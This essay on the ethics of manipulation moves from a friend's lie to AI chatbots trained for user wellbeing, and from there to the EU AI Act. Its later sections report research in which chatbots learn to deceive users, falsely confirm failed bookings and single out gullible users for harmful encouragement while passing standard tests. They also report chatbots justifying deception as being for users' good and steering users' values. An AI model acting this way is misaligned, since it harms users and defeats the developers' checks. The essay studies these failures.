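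Tonya would have a complaint against Irving even if he did not look down on her. Some philosophers think paternalism is wrong because paternalists see themselves as superior and treat other people like children who do not understand what is good for them. *Paternalistic persuasion* rejects this view because, when a doctor operates on a patient against his will, the insult is not the biggest problem. A lie is much less invasive than an operation, and Tonya might well feel insulted if she found out. But Irving may not feel superior to her at all. He may have lied because he once went back to a bad partner himself and wished that somebody had lied to him.

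Marcia Baron also focuses on the manipulator's character. She treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess: trying too hard to influence others, or doing it in the wrong way or for the wrong ends. The opposite vice is holding back when you should step in, for example by letting a drunk friend drive home. Irving would likewise have been at fault if he had kept out of Tonya's life altogether. But a friend who kept giving Tonya good reasons after she had asked him to stop would be interfering too much without manipulating her, so excess alone does not explain what is wrong with manipulation.

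### Does manipulation only infringe other rights?

Sophie Gibert denies that manipulation is a distinct kind of wrong. In her summary of her argument in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), she rejects the common view that manipulation is wrong because it impairs, circumvents or non-rationally influences a person's practical reasoning. She defends instead what she calls the Reductive View, on which manipulation is wrong if and only if, and because, it infringes one of the person's other rights against interference.

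Gibert argues from examples, several of which appear in Parmer's (2024) reply in *Manipulation in Work and Play*. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the sweaters and ties will seem cheap by comparison. A lawyer picks an expert witness partly because he is charismatic and a family man. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe so that he will take foolish risks. Each makes somebody reason worse without doing much harm or violating any right we normally think people have. Gibert's intuition is that none of these acts is wrong in any respect. If she is right, making someone reason worse cannot be what makes manipulation wrong in other cases either.

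Gibert's view of Tonya's case would depend on which tactic Irving used. In a similar example of hers, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is not tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert thinks this wrongs Tom because he has a right not to be misled, and Irving's lie presumably infringes the same right. But suppose that instead of lying, Irving sulks whenever Tonya talks about going back, and she eventually drops the idea to keep the peace. Friends do not normally have a right that we never sulk at them. Gibert would have to find some other right that Irving has infringed, or conclude that he has done nothing wrong.

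Parmer thinks the Molly example shows the weakness of Gibert's whole approach. Gibert relies on a right against being misled but denies that there is a right against being manipulated, and she has no general theory of such rights to explain the difference. Parmer also points out that people often complain of being manipulated. If Gibert is right, this complaint either turns into a different one, such as "you lied to me", or fails, so she needs to explain why so many people make the same mistake. This is not much of a problem for Irving's lie, since "you lied to me" is a good complaint. It is more of a problem for the sulking, where "you manipulated me" seems to be just what Tonya would want to say.

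Parmer has two replies to the examples themselves. First, people do dispute the morality of hard selling, courtroom tactics and psychological games in sport, so we should not rely on Gibert's intuition that they are innocent. Second, even if these tactics are permissible, the conventions of competition may make them so. Basketball players accept certain kinds of trickery for the sake of a good game. The second reply works well for basketball but less well for the shop, since a customer looking for a sweater has not entered a contest, so Parmer has to rely on the first reply there.

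No such convention covers what Irving did. Tonya did not think of their conversation as a game, and she had every reason to expect him to be straightforward with her. Gibert's examples are good evidence that manipulation is sometimes innocent, but they come from settings quite unlike a friendship, so they do not show that Irving's sulking was innocent.

### Is most manipulation harmless?

Sarah Buss accepts that we sometimes have a duty not to manipulate people, but thinks this duty has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". The Stanford Encyclopedia divides her 2005 argument into two parts. First, manipulators usually leave people able to choose and rely on that ability, as Irving relied on Tonya to make the final decision. Second, an autonomous person would not necessarily reject manipulation, because much of it is benign and even valuable. Her main example is romantic love,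 which often involves, and may require, behaviour that we could fairly call manipulative.

A defender of the autonomy explanation can answer the first part by saying that people lose some autonomy when they choose under pressure or on false information, even though they still choose. The defender can answer the second part by saying that manipulation is not wrong if an autonomous person would welcome it. But Tonya might well have welcomed Irving's lie if someone had described it to her on the day she left. If that means the lie was not wrong, Irving had no reason to prefer an honest method, and the autonomy explanation no longer supports the judgement it was meant to explain.

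Shlomo Cohen goes further than Buss, arguing in his 2025 book that "manipulation" is a cluster concept, one with several typical features, none of which every case must have. An influence is more clearly manipulative the more it resembles operating a person like a machine. Contributing features include getting into someone's head, exploiting psychological weaknesses, hiding what one is doing, departing from what people expect in the situation and having effects the person does not want. Cases range from clear manipulation to clearly innocent influence, with no sharp boundary between them.

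Irving's lie has most of these features. He plays on Tonya's fear of losing her friends, he hides what he is doing, and she does not expect it from him. But part of her wants the result, so the lie is a slightly less clear case of manipulation than the same lie told to keep her with the partner. So benefit matters a little to what counts as manipulation, at least when the person wants the benefit. It could decide a borderline case, but a well-aimed lie would still be manipulation because it would have too many of the other features.

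Cohen's *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* accepts that manipulation is often morally bad but denies that it is inherently so. Cohen's *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* argues that manipulation is not pro tanto wrong, because no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. It also argues that manipulation is not even pro tanto bad, because it is so important to a good human life, helping people to cooperate and to overcome psychological barriers when rational persuasion would be useless or make things worse.

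The first argument has a gap. Even if no single feature makes every case of manipulation wrong, each case might still be wrong for its own reason. Irving's sulking, unlike his lie, is not deceptive, but it may be wrong because it puts pressure on Tonya. To close the gap, Cohen needs cases of manipulation with nothing wrong in them. His examples of people calming one another's insecurities may be such cases. If you laugh a little too warmly at a nervous guest's joke so that she will relax and join in, it is hard to say what you have done wrong.

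It is debatable whether that laugh is manipulation at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies to Cohen that a morally neutral definition leaves out much of what people mean by the word, since calling an influence manipulative usually criticises it. It adds that even with a neutral definition, we would still have to explain why the wrongful cases are wrong. Noggle agrees with Cohen that manipulation is everywhere but finds this less reassuring. In his 1996 paper, he counts manipulation among the most common ways people wrong each other, particularly those they are close to.

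### How wrong could it be?

Philosophers also disagree about how strong the objection to manipulation is. If manipulation were absolutely wrong, no benefit could justify it. The Encyclopedia tests this idea with a less sympathetic Tonya, a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city. Irving, now an FBI interrogator, manipulates her into revealing where it is. Hardly anyone would say he should let the bomb go off instead, just as hardly anyone agrees with Kant that we must never lie.

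A weaker view is that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong. The interrogator is right to manipulate the terrorist because many lives are at stake, but there is still a moral reason against it. If he could find the bomb just as easily without manipulating her or doing anything comparably bad, he should.

A still weaker view is that manipulation is only presumptively wrong, or *prima facie* wrong, as philosophers often call it. We should assume that it is wrong unless something about the situation defeats that assumption, in which case no reason against it remains. On this view the interrogator may have no moral reason to look for another method. Parmer, who says that manipulation is "wrong by default", describes the difference as one between exceptions, where other considerations outweigh the objection to manipulation, and exemptions, where the objection doesn't apply in the first place.

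Baron combines the last two views. Manipulation is presumptively wrong, but settings such as plays and games can defeat the presumption. Where nothing defeats it, manipulation is pro tanto wrong, though a large enough benefit may still outweigh the wrong.

We need to know whether Tonya's case is an exception or an exemption. One test is whether Irving owes her an apology. Gibert applies this test to a negotiator who manipulates a hostage taker into surrendering by playing on his fragile masculinity. Nobody owes the hostage taker an apology, so she concludes that the manipulation was not wrong even by default. Parmer replies that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, although locking people up is wrong by default. By taking hostages, he has forfeited his normal claims. Tonya has not forfeited hers, so the test is more useful in her case. If Irving told her the truth a year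 later, it would be natural for him to apologize, even if he added that he would do it again.

### Would an honest method have been better?

A better test is to compare Irving's lie with an honest method that would have worked just as well. Suppose on the day she left, Tonya wrote down what her partner had done to her. Irving could have asked her to reread it, and this would have been just as certain to keep her away. We then ask whether he should have done that instead of lying.

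Tonya gets the same protection from her partner whether Irving lies or uses the honest method. If he should have chosen the honest method, the reason must be something about the lie, which would suggest that manipulation can be wrong in one respect even when it does only good. If it isn't true that he should have chosen it, that would suggest either that something defeated the presumption against manipulation or that only harm matters.

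The comparison is fair only if the two methods have the same side effects. The lie might come out and destroy Tonya's trust in Irving, and it leaves her with a false belief about her friends. Someone who thinks only harm matters could prefer the honest method for those reasons alone, so we have to suppose that she never discovers the lie and soon stops worrying about her friends. The answer still seems to be yes, but it is less certain, because our reactions to lies come from ordinary life, where lies usually have side effects. A welfarist could say that we are applying a good habit to an artificial case where it serves no purpose.

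In some other cases the test's answer is no, which is a reason to take it seriously. A poker player who could win a hand either by bluffing or by holding better cards has no moral reason to prefer the better cards. She would have such a reason if manipulation were always pro tanto wrong. Together, the two answers support Baron's combined view. The rules of poker defeat the presumption against manipulation, but nothing in Irving and Tonya's friendship does. If Tonya's safety was enough to outweigh the wrong, what Irving did was an exception.

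Even if Irving should have preferred the written record to lying, that does not show which explanation of the wrong is correct, because the record would also have left Tonya's autonomy intact, avoided imposing his end on her and respected any right she has not to be misled. Changing the tactic helps to separate these explanations. Suppose Irving sulks instead, without telling a lie. If he should still have preferred the record, Gibert has to identify a right that sulking infringes. If we object only to the lie, her view looks much better. It seems that he should have preferred the record to sulking too, though less strongly.

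In practice, Irving will seldom find an honest method that works as well as lying. Suppose the lie has a 90% chance of keeping Tonya away and the written record has an 80% chance. Using the record would raise the chance that she returns to someone who hurts her from 10% to 20%, so he could reasonably decide to lie. If he were trying to get her to join a pension plan, he should use the honest method even with the same difference in odds, because he could ask her again next month. Manipulation can therefore be pro tanto wrong in both cases, but only the first has enough at stake to justify it. He should also have made some effort to find out what the honest method could do. If he lied because it was quicker, he cannot defend himself by saying that nothing else would have worked.

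### What can a defender of beneficial manipulation still say?

Someone who thinks Irving did the right thing can still accept that he manipulated Tonya. If you smash a car window to rescue a child from the heat, the rescue justifies the damage, but you have still broken the window. Benefit can justify manipulation in the same way. A defender of Irving can point out that Tonya was in danger, that he had tried talking to her honestly, and that he was trying to bring about something she had chosen for herself. These points bear on whether he was right to manipulate her, but they don't show that he did something other than manipulate her.

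A defender could also follow Cohen and say that some beneficial manipulation is not wrong in any respect. But that is a claim about how to judge manipulation, so Irving's lie would still count as manipulation.

The lie is still manipulation, and that affects what Irving should do next. If the good result had turned the lie into ordinary help, he could tell her another whenever she wavered. As it is, he has a reason to tell her the truth about her friends once she is safe, and to try the written record first if she thinks of going back again.

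## What happens when an AI system is built to improve its users' wellbeing?

Unlike Irving, who had to think about one friend and one lie, a company that wants its chatbot to do people good has to decide in advance what kinds of influence to encourage, for millions of users it will never meet. It does this largely through training, which makes some responses more common by rewarding them. At present, companies mostly reward responses that people say they prefer. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this works badly when people ask for help with relationships, habits and hard decisions, because what they want to hear is often not what would help them. The paper proposes that companies offer at least one optional mode that aims at users' long-term wellbeing.

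Such a system would be trained with a wellbeing objective, which rewards it for raising some measure of how well its users are doing. This is probably better than rewarding flattery, but it applies a benefit test to everything the system does in training. A lie that does as much good as an explanation earns the same reward, and a lie that does slightly more good earns more.

### Why would the system manipulate anyone?

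In reinforcement learning, a system tries different responses, and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. If a manipulative response sometimes turns up and scores well, training will reinforce it, even if nobody planned or wanted manipulation.

Suppose a man who has had a heart attack is afraid to exercise, although gentle exercise would do him good. A chatbot could explain the risks and benefits. It could sign him up for a class every weekday, which he would have to cancel each time he didn't want to go. Or it could tell him that nobody with his condition has a second attack while exercising, which is comforting but false. Say these options raise his wellbeing by 3, 4 and 5 units, respectively. A chatbot rewarded only for raising wellbeing will learn to tell him the falsehood.

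A better measure of wellbeing would help catch some lies. If the man is likely to find out and stop trusting the chatbot, a measure that follows him for a year will record the damage. But long-term results arrive late and are expensive to collect, so developers tend to train on substitutes such as engagement. Anderson and colleagues suggest three alternatives, from least to most expensive. The first is to score single replies for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as keeping emotional support separate from agreement. The second is to train another model to predict the outcome of a conversation from part of it. The third is to follow up with people and reward the kinds of conversation that left them with less regret or more clarity. All three could catch harmful falsehoods, but they would miss beneficial ones, because even a perfect measure of wellbeing would correctly record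 the good those falsehoods did.

### A penalty or a limit?

The obvious remedy is to make manipulation cost something. Suppose the developers can also measure how manipulative each response is, and give the explanation 0 units, the default 1 and the falsehood 3. They then subtract k points of reward for every unit of manipulation:

| Response | Wellbeing gain | Manipulation | Score if k = 0.25 | Score if k = 0.75 | Score if k = 2 |
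|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Strong default | 4 | 1 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 2 |
| Comforting falsehood | 5 | 3 | 4.25 | 2.75 | −1 |

The falsehood scores 5 − 3k and the default scores 4 − k, so the falsehood scores highest when k is below 0.5. The default scores highest when k is between 0.5 and 1. Above 1, the explanation scores highest because the default's extra unit of wellbeing is smaller than its penalty.

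A large enough benefit would still lead the system to manipulate even when k is 2, which seems safe here, just as it did with the fixed penalty on the employer's lie. The system would choose a falsehood with benefit G over the explanation whenever G − 3k is more than 3, so G must be above 9 when k is 2 and above 303 when k is 100. The system would therefore be most likely to lie to the people who would gain the most from exercise.

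With a strict limit, the developers instead tell the system to choose whichever response does the most good without exceeding a certain amount of manipulation. The system explains if the limit is 0 and uses the default if the limit is 1. It doesn't tell the falsehood under either limit, whether the falsehood is worth 5 units or 5,000.

One objection to a strict limit is that the penalty is more humane. If manipulation is only pro tanto wrong, a large enough benefit can justify it, and a husband who lies about the sleeping pills to save his wife has done the right thing. A system with a strict limit would tell her where they are, or at best say nothing. This is a good objection, but the husband knows his wife and is judging a single emergency. Training pushes a system to find every case in which the estimated benefit of lying outweighs the penalty, and those estimates are often wrong. A system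 that always picks the response with the highest estimated benefit will also tend to pick responses whose benefit it has overestimated. The limit protects against this because it doesn't depend on benefit, whereas a large enough overestimate will outweigh the penalty. A system that may not lie can still decline to answer, or call someone who is able to help.

Both rules need a measure of manipulation that does not depend on benefit. If the developers counted influence as manipulative only when it did harm, the helpful falsehood would score 0 for manipulation, so it would incur no penalty and fall within any limit. Anderson and colleagues want training to bound manipulation explicitly, which is closer to a limit than a penalty, but they leave open how to measure it.

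Manipulation is hard to measure. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, two trained raters scored 17 conversations for manipulation on a scale from 1 to 5, and they gave the same score only 35% of the time. Scoring errors can make either rule fail. If a rater gave the comforting falsehood 1 unit of manipulation instead of 3, it would beat the default at every k and beat the explanation at any k below 2. It would also pass a limit of 1.

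### What if the system can change the standard?

People's values change, and a chatbot that talks to someone every day can help change them, so what counts as wellbeing for the man can change too. A user might score higher on a life satisfaction questionnaire because her life has improved, or because the chatbot has persuaded her to expect less from life. A nudge can also cause the user to approve of it later, and training a system to get approval rewards nudges that do this.

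Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual model of reinforcement learning uses a single reward function to score everything the system does. Their model has a separate reward function for each state of mind the person might be in, and the system's actions can change that state of mind. The same action can therefore score well under the reward function the person ends up with and badly under the one they had before.

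In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob does not want to see them, so the first showing scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later showing at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories at every one of H steps scores −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100(H − 2). The total is 0 over two steps and 800 over ten. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they happen will therefore convert him if it plans three or more steps ahead.

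Carroll and colleagues prove this result for any case with two possible states of mind where the person cannot return from the second to the first. If the best average score available after changing the person is higher than the best available without changing them, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change them. Planning less far ahead does not solve the problem, because some tricks raise the score immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but loses trust later, and only a system that looks ahead will take the lost trust into account.

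We cannot tell from Bob's numbers alone that the influence is bad. They would be the same if the conspiracy theories were early morning runs, which he hates at first and comes to love. Many people would thank a coach who got them through the first week of running. Carroll and colleagues make the same observation about their own examples and conclude that the right objective may sometimes be impossible to identify from the mathematics alone.

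They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose values judge the system:

| Values that judge the system | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's values at each moment | It pays to give people values that are easier to satisfy |
| The person's values at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's values at the start | The system may hold people to views they would have outgrown, or lead them into lives they come to hate |
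| The values they would have had at each moment without the system | The system cannot help them improve on those values, and some unwanted influence still pays |
| Their values at each moment, if the system leaves the development of those values alone | The system may have to do nothing |
| Their values now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One set of values chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still lead people away from it |
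| Every set of values they could come to have, all of which must accept the system's behaviour over inaction | The system may have to do nothing |

A system that sticks to the values people start with can still make them miserable. Derek, for example, dreams of being a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he suffers 10 units of misery per step by his new standards.

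The last objective in the table, which is the most careful, permits influence only if every version of the person would prefer it to no influence. For Bob, this means the system can only do nothing. But the rule can also be too permissive. It would let a system nudge Pettigrew's second woman into adopting, because she prefers parenthood before and after she adopts, even though adopting leaves her far less satisfied.

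Carroll and colleagues do not think the problem is hopeless. People help one another acceptably without a theory of which self they are helping, and perhaps AI systems can too. But if a developer measures how manipulative a chatbot is by asking users whether they felt manipulated, the chatbot can learn to improve that score too, by manipulating users in ways they do not notice.

### What does training on feedback produce?

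In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a chatbot learns from its users' reactions. They took Llama 3 8B, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and had other AI models play the users and give each conversation a thumbs up or down. They trained the chatbot on these ratings, then repeated the process with new conversations. The simulated users wanted therapy, help with a booking, advice on a risky choice or a chat about politics.

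The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs. When its booking tool failed, it told people the booking had gone through. In the most important experiment, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded it for harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this chatbot and the one the researchers had started with.

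This result affects how a developer should limit manipulation. If the limit is an average of 0.1 units per conversation, a system could tell a three-unit falsehood to 2% of its users, be completely honest with the rest, and stay within the limit with an average of 0.06. The limit therefore has to apply to each conversation, and someone has to check the conversations with the most vulnerable people.

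Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm, with mixed success. Adding ordinary safety data did little to make the therapy chatbot less harmful, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk people out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Strict limits on manipulation can fail in this way because they stop only the manipulation that a detector catches.

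The researchers also let one of the trained chatbots write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified the harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and it was often willing to deceive people supposedly for their own good. This shows that a system can produce kind reasons for whatever its training rewarded, but not that the chatbot meant well, because written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply. A developer who accepted those reasons as evidence of good intentions would have approved the chatbot.

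These users were simulated, and the researchers admit that one of their set-ups was unrealistic. The systems were also rewarded for approval rather than wellbeing, so the experiment tests what systems do with a measure they can influence. A measure of wellbeing based on users' own reports would have the same weakness.

Later work suggests that user feedback is only one source of the trouble. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, through every saved stage of several models whose training is fully public. Most of it seems to come from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and from fine-tuning on example answers, both of which happen before training on people's preferences. This does not contradict the earlier experiment, in which a finished model developed new habits. But a company could not make its chatbot honest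 just by ignoring the thumbs up, because the model already tends to tell people what they want to hear before anyone adds a wellbeing objective.

### How easily can AI systems steer people?

Experiments with real people leave little doubt that chatbots can steer them. They provide much less evidence on whether chatbots can manipulate people for their own benefit, because most of the experiments didn't test this.

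In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to imagine either buying something or dealing with an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again. One group had a neutral chatbot, a second had one with instructions to steer them towards a particular harmful option, and a third had one with the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics.

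In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative chatbot and in 12.8% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, they switched in about 60% of cases with the manipulative chatbots. The rate for the neutral one was 28.3% according to the paper's results section and 35.8% according to its abstract, but the gap is large on either figure. Adding a list of tactics to a chatbot's hidden goal made no significant difference to how often people switched.

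People's opinions of the chatbots were a poor guide to what they had done. Between 76% and 87% of people who talked to a manipulative chatbot found it helpful. A company that measured benefit by such ratings would have concluded that most of these users were better off.

However, Sabour and colleagues could not have detected beneficial manipulation, because their manipulative chatbots always steered people towards a harmful option and earned no points if the person chose the best one. A chatbot that tricked people into choosing the best option would have looked like a success.

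In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a side to argue for, without requiring that side to be harmful. Examples included supporting or opposing a policy, favouring a safe or a risky investment fund, and preferring one of two invented food supplements. One group of participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked to a model with the same hidden goal but instructions not to deceive anyone. A third group read cards that argued for one side.

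In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first model's replies contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to guilt or a false sense of urgency. The second model's rate was 8.8%. The lower figure is more worrying for anyone designing a wellbeing objective, because such an objective also gives a system a goal without telling it to manipulate. Some of these cues may have been innocent, though, since the count includes appeals to fear, and fear is sometimes justified, as with the photograph of the diseased lung.

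The tactics often added little, and in the policy conversations the two models were about equally persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, while maligning other people or groups was associated with more. The models were most effective on finance and least effective on health. On health, talking to the model without manipulative instructions was less likely than reading the cards to strengthen people's existing views. The study could not measure benefit, because choosing an imaginary supplement makes nobody better or worse off.

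*The Hidden Puppet Master* comes closest to testing beneficial manipulation. Its 1,035 participants each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. In four of the six conditions, the chatbot had a hidden aim and was prompted to use manipulative tactics. The aim was harmful in two of those conditions, for instance making the user dependent on the chatbot, and was meant to be good for people in the other two. Within each pair, only one chatbot had a profile of the user. Participants rated a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

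People's ratings moved by nearly 16 points on average, in either direction, though the typical person barely moved and a minority moved a long way. Giving the chatbot a harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that someone would shift towards the harmful belief. Afterwards, participants answered separate questions about whether the chatbot had pushed them towards something harmful, whether it had pushed them towards something beneficial, and how manipulative it had been. Separate questions are the right way to ask because they let someone say that a chatbot was both manipulative and good for them.

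The design still doesn't measure wellbeing. Someone can come to believe that overwork improves people's lives without working any extra hours. The researchers also judged which aims were good, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* itself warns that what is good for society can be paternalistic towards the individual. To find beneficial manipulation, researchers would have to give a chatbot a good aim, let it use manipulative methods, and follow people for long enough to see how their wellbeing changed. They would also need a comparison group whose chatbot pursued the same aim honestly.

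Telling people about manipulation as it happens can weaken it considerably. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people take advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For some, the screen labelled each manipulative tactic, explained it and showed the aim it might serve. These people moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than the others.

The same method might supply the missing measure of manipulation. If an influence mostly disappears when people learn how it works, it depended on their not knowing, whether or not it did them good. Many ordinary nudges would do fairly well by that measure, since they seem to be about as effective when people know about them. But Smith and colleagues told people about a harmful aim as well as a tactic, and learning of the aim could itself have made people resist. Repeating the experiment with a good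 aim would show how much of the 78% came from exposing the tactic.

### What can be said for AI nudging?

Apps designed to keep people scrolling already influence them, so a system that tries to do them good could be a clear improvement. Good therapists and coaches sometimes disagree with their clients, and Anderson and colleagues want a chatbot to be free to do the same. In their proposal, users choose whether the chatbot carries out their requests, thinks things through with them or challenges them. When it challenges them, it gives a brief reason tied to their stated goals, and they can overrule it. This deals with much of the worry about manipulation, because users have agreed to be challenged and can see why it is happening. Anderson and colleagues concede that some paternalism remains, since the way a company labels and presents the modes will also steer people.

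There is some evidence that AI influence can help. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, people who talked to the neutral chatbot switched to the best option in about 30% of cases, compared with 4% to 13% for the manipulative chatbots. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so some of these people might have switched anyway. *The Hidden Puppet Master* cites a 2024 study in which conversations with an AI system lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. It also cites a 2026 study in which AI models persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories, so whether the technique helps depends on who uses it. *Responsible Personalisation* describes an experiment in which a physical robot tutor that adapted to each learner taught people more than the same tutoring from a voice or a figure on a screen.

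Effects on people's lives are harder to find. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and others on personal advice from AI, which found that people readily followed the advice but their wellbeing did not improve. They also cite experiments in which flattering chatbots made people more dependent and less inclined to act for the good of others. Following advice is a change in behaviour, so the number of users who follow a health app's advice does not show that any of them are healthier.

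The best argument for AI help may be that it makes manipulation less necessary. A cafeteria manager moves the fruit to influence what diners choose because she can't discuss lunch with each of them, whereas a chatbot can ask each person what they want and answer their questions for as long as they like. It could also spare people nudges that don't suit them, for example by asking each household whether it wanted the energy reports that Allcott and Kessler studied.

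Explanation also seems to work. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* cites research in which the amount of factual information in an AI system's replies mattered more for political persuasion than tailoring the replies to each person. Suppose a better explanation raised the heart patient's gain from 3 to 4.5. It would then beat the default even with no penalty, and it would beat the comforting falsehood once k exceeded one-sixth. Developers who improve the honest option can rely much less on measuring manipulation exactly.

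### How does an AI system differ from a human nudger?

A cafeteria manager puts the fruit in the same place for everybody, but a chatbot can use a different approach on each person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalised systems, but warns that a model with information about someone's biases and emotional weak points could use whatever framing is most likely to overcome their resistance. The model could also gradually shift the person's preferences to suit its own objectives and then appear only to be serving those preferences, which the paper calls "preference laundering".

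It is uncertain how much personal tailoring adds to persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes one study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive and another in which personalisation had only small effects. But these results are averages, which can hide what happens to a few people. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot treated 98% of people properly, and an average over everyone would not have shown how it treated the other 2%.

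Repetition matters too, because a chatbot can have the same conversation with someone every night. Anderson and colleagues imagine a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's mixed romantic signals. Telling her once that the other person is probably busy does no harm, but telling her this for weeks could stop her from facing the truth, even though no single reply would look manipulative to a reviewer. Each reply would pass a limit on individual replies, so a developer would also need a limit that covers the whole relationship.

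A friend who often tells kind lies affects a few people, who can talk to each other and work out that he does it. If a chatbot with 100 million users learns to mislead the most trusting 2%, it misleads two million people, and none of them sees the answers the others get.

The last difference is that nobody can be sure what a chatbot intends, or whether it intends anything. Several tests of manipulation depend on what the influencer believed or cared about. Klenk's chapter *The Ethics of Generative AI* points out that people tend to experience a chatbot's words as if they came from someone with intentions, even when they don't believe the chatbot has any. A user may therefore trust a chatbot's apparent concern for her when it has none, or none that anyone can verify.

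In one respect, though, a chatbot is easier to investigate than a person. Klenk's test depends on whether an influencer would have used another method if this one had not shown people their reasons. We can only guess what Irving would have done, but an investigator can rerun a chatbot conversation with one thing changed. Williams and colleagues did this with two nearly identical users, one gullible and one independent. Their chatbot encouraged the gullible user to take drugs and gave the independent one sound advice. The reasons against taking drugs were the same for both, so the chatbot was responding to the gullibility. An investigator could do the same with the heart patient by making him more trusting, leaving his heart as it is, and checking whether the chatbot still tells him the truth. This check doesn't require knowing whether he ends up better off. But it can miss a chatbot that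 misleads everyone in the same way, so the investigator would also have to change the medical facts and see whether the comforting answer changes with them.

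## What do laws and AI developers' rules say about influence that benefits the user?

Lawmakers and AI companies have to write rules about manipulation before philosophers have agreed on what it is, and their rules differ most over influence that benefits the user. Suppose a man tells an AI health assistant that his chest feels tight when he climbs the stairs. Based on the medical evidence, his chance of serious heart disease is 5%, but the assistant tells him it is 60%, because people who hear small numbers tend to put off seeing a doctor. He goes the next morning, and the doctor finds a blocked artery in time to treat it.

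The assistant breaks a rule against deceptive methods by giving the false figure, but it breaks a rule against harm only if somebody ends up worse off. The European Union's AI Act combines the two kinds of rule by banning certain methods of influence only when they cause significant harm or are likely to.

### What does the AI Act ban?

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act contains the main ban on manipulation. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* quotes the text and divides it into conditions, all of which must hold:

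- Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". As a result, people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

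The health assistant is on the market, and its technique looks deceptive. The Act does not define deceptive techniques, but the Commission takes them to involve presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour. The company need not have planned this. Citing Carroll and colleagues' work on AI manipulation, the Commission notes in its guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. A chatbot that merely gets a figure wrong may not be using a deceptive technique if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards, but the Commission does not extend this exception to systems intended for sensitive uses such as health.

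The assistant also distorts the man's decision. In the Commission's view, an informed decision requires understanding the options and their risks, and he thinks his risk is 12 times its actual level. Regulators would normally consider the effect on an average member of the group a system targets. They can also consider the effect on particular individuals when a system tailors its influence to each person. This would matter if a chatbot misled only its most trusting users.

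Only the harm condition is missing. The man is better off, so a regulator could not apply the ban based on his conversation alone. But the ban also covers harm that is reasonably likely, and the company has many other users. Suppose the assistant gives the same false figure to 1,000 people with his symptom. About 50 of them have serious heart disease and may benefit. The other 950 have a bad night and an unnecessary appointment. That is probably not enough harm for the ban to apply, because the Commission treats short-term, reversible effects as less significant unless they happen often. But if the company could have foreseen that some of the 950 would have risky tests they did not need, the ban might apply, even though the assistant saved the man's life.

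Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It bans an AI system only if the system exploits that vulnerability, materially distorts the person's behaviour or aims to, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Regulators don't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, since these people may already find informed decisions difficult. One of the Commission's examples is a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability here, because anyone can be lonely, but Article 5(1)(a) may cover a system that exploits it. If the man with chest pains were 85 and confused, and the assistant used his confusion to frighten him into going to the doctor, it would break neither ban unless it caused significant harm or was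 reasonably likely to.

### What stays lawful when the person benefits?

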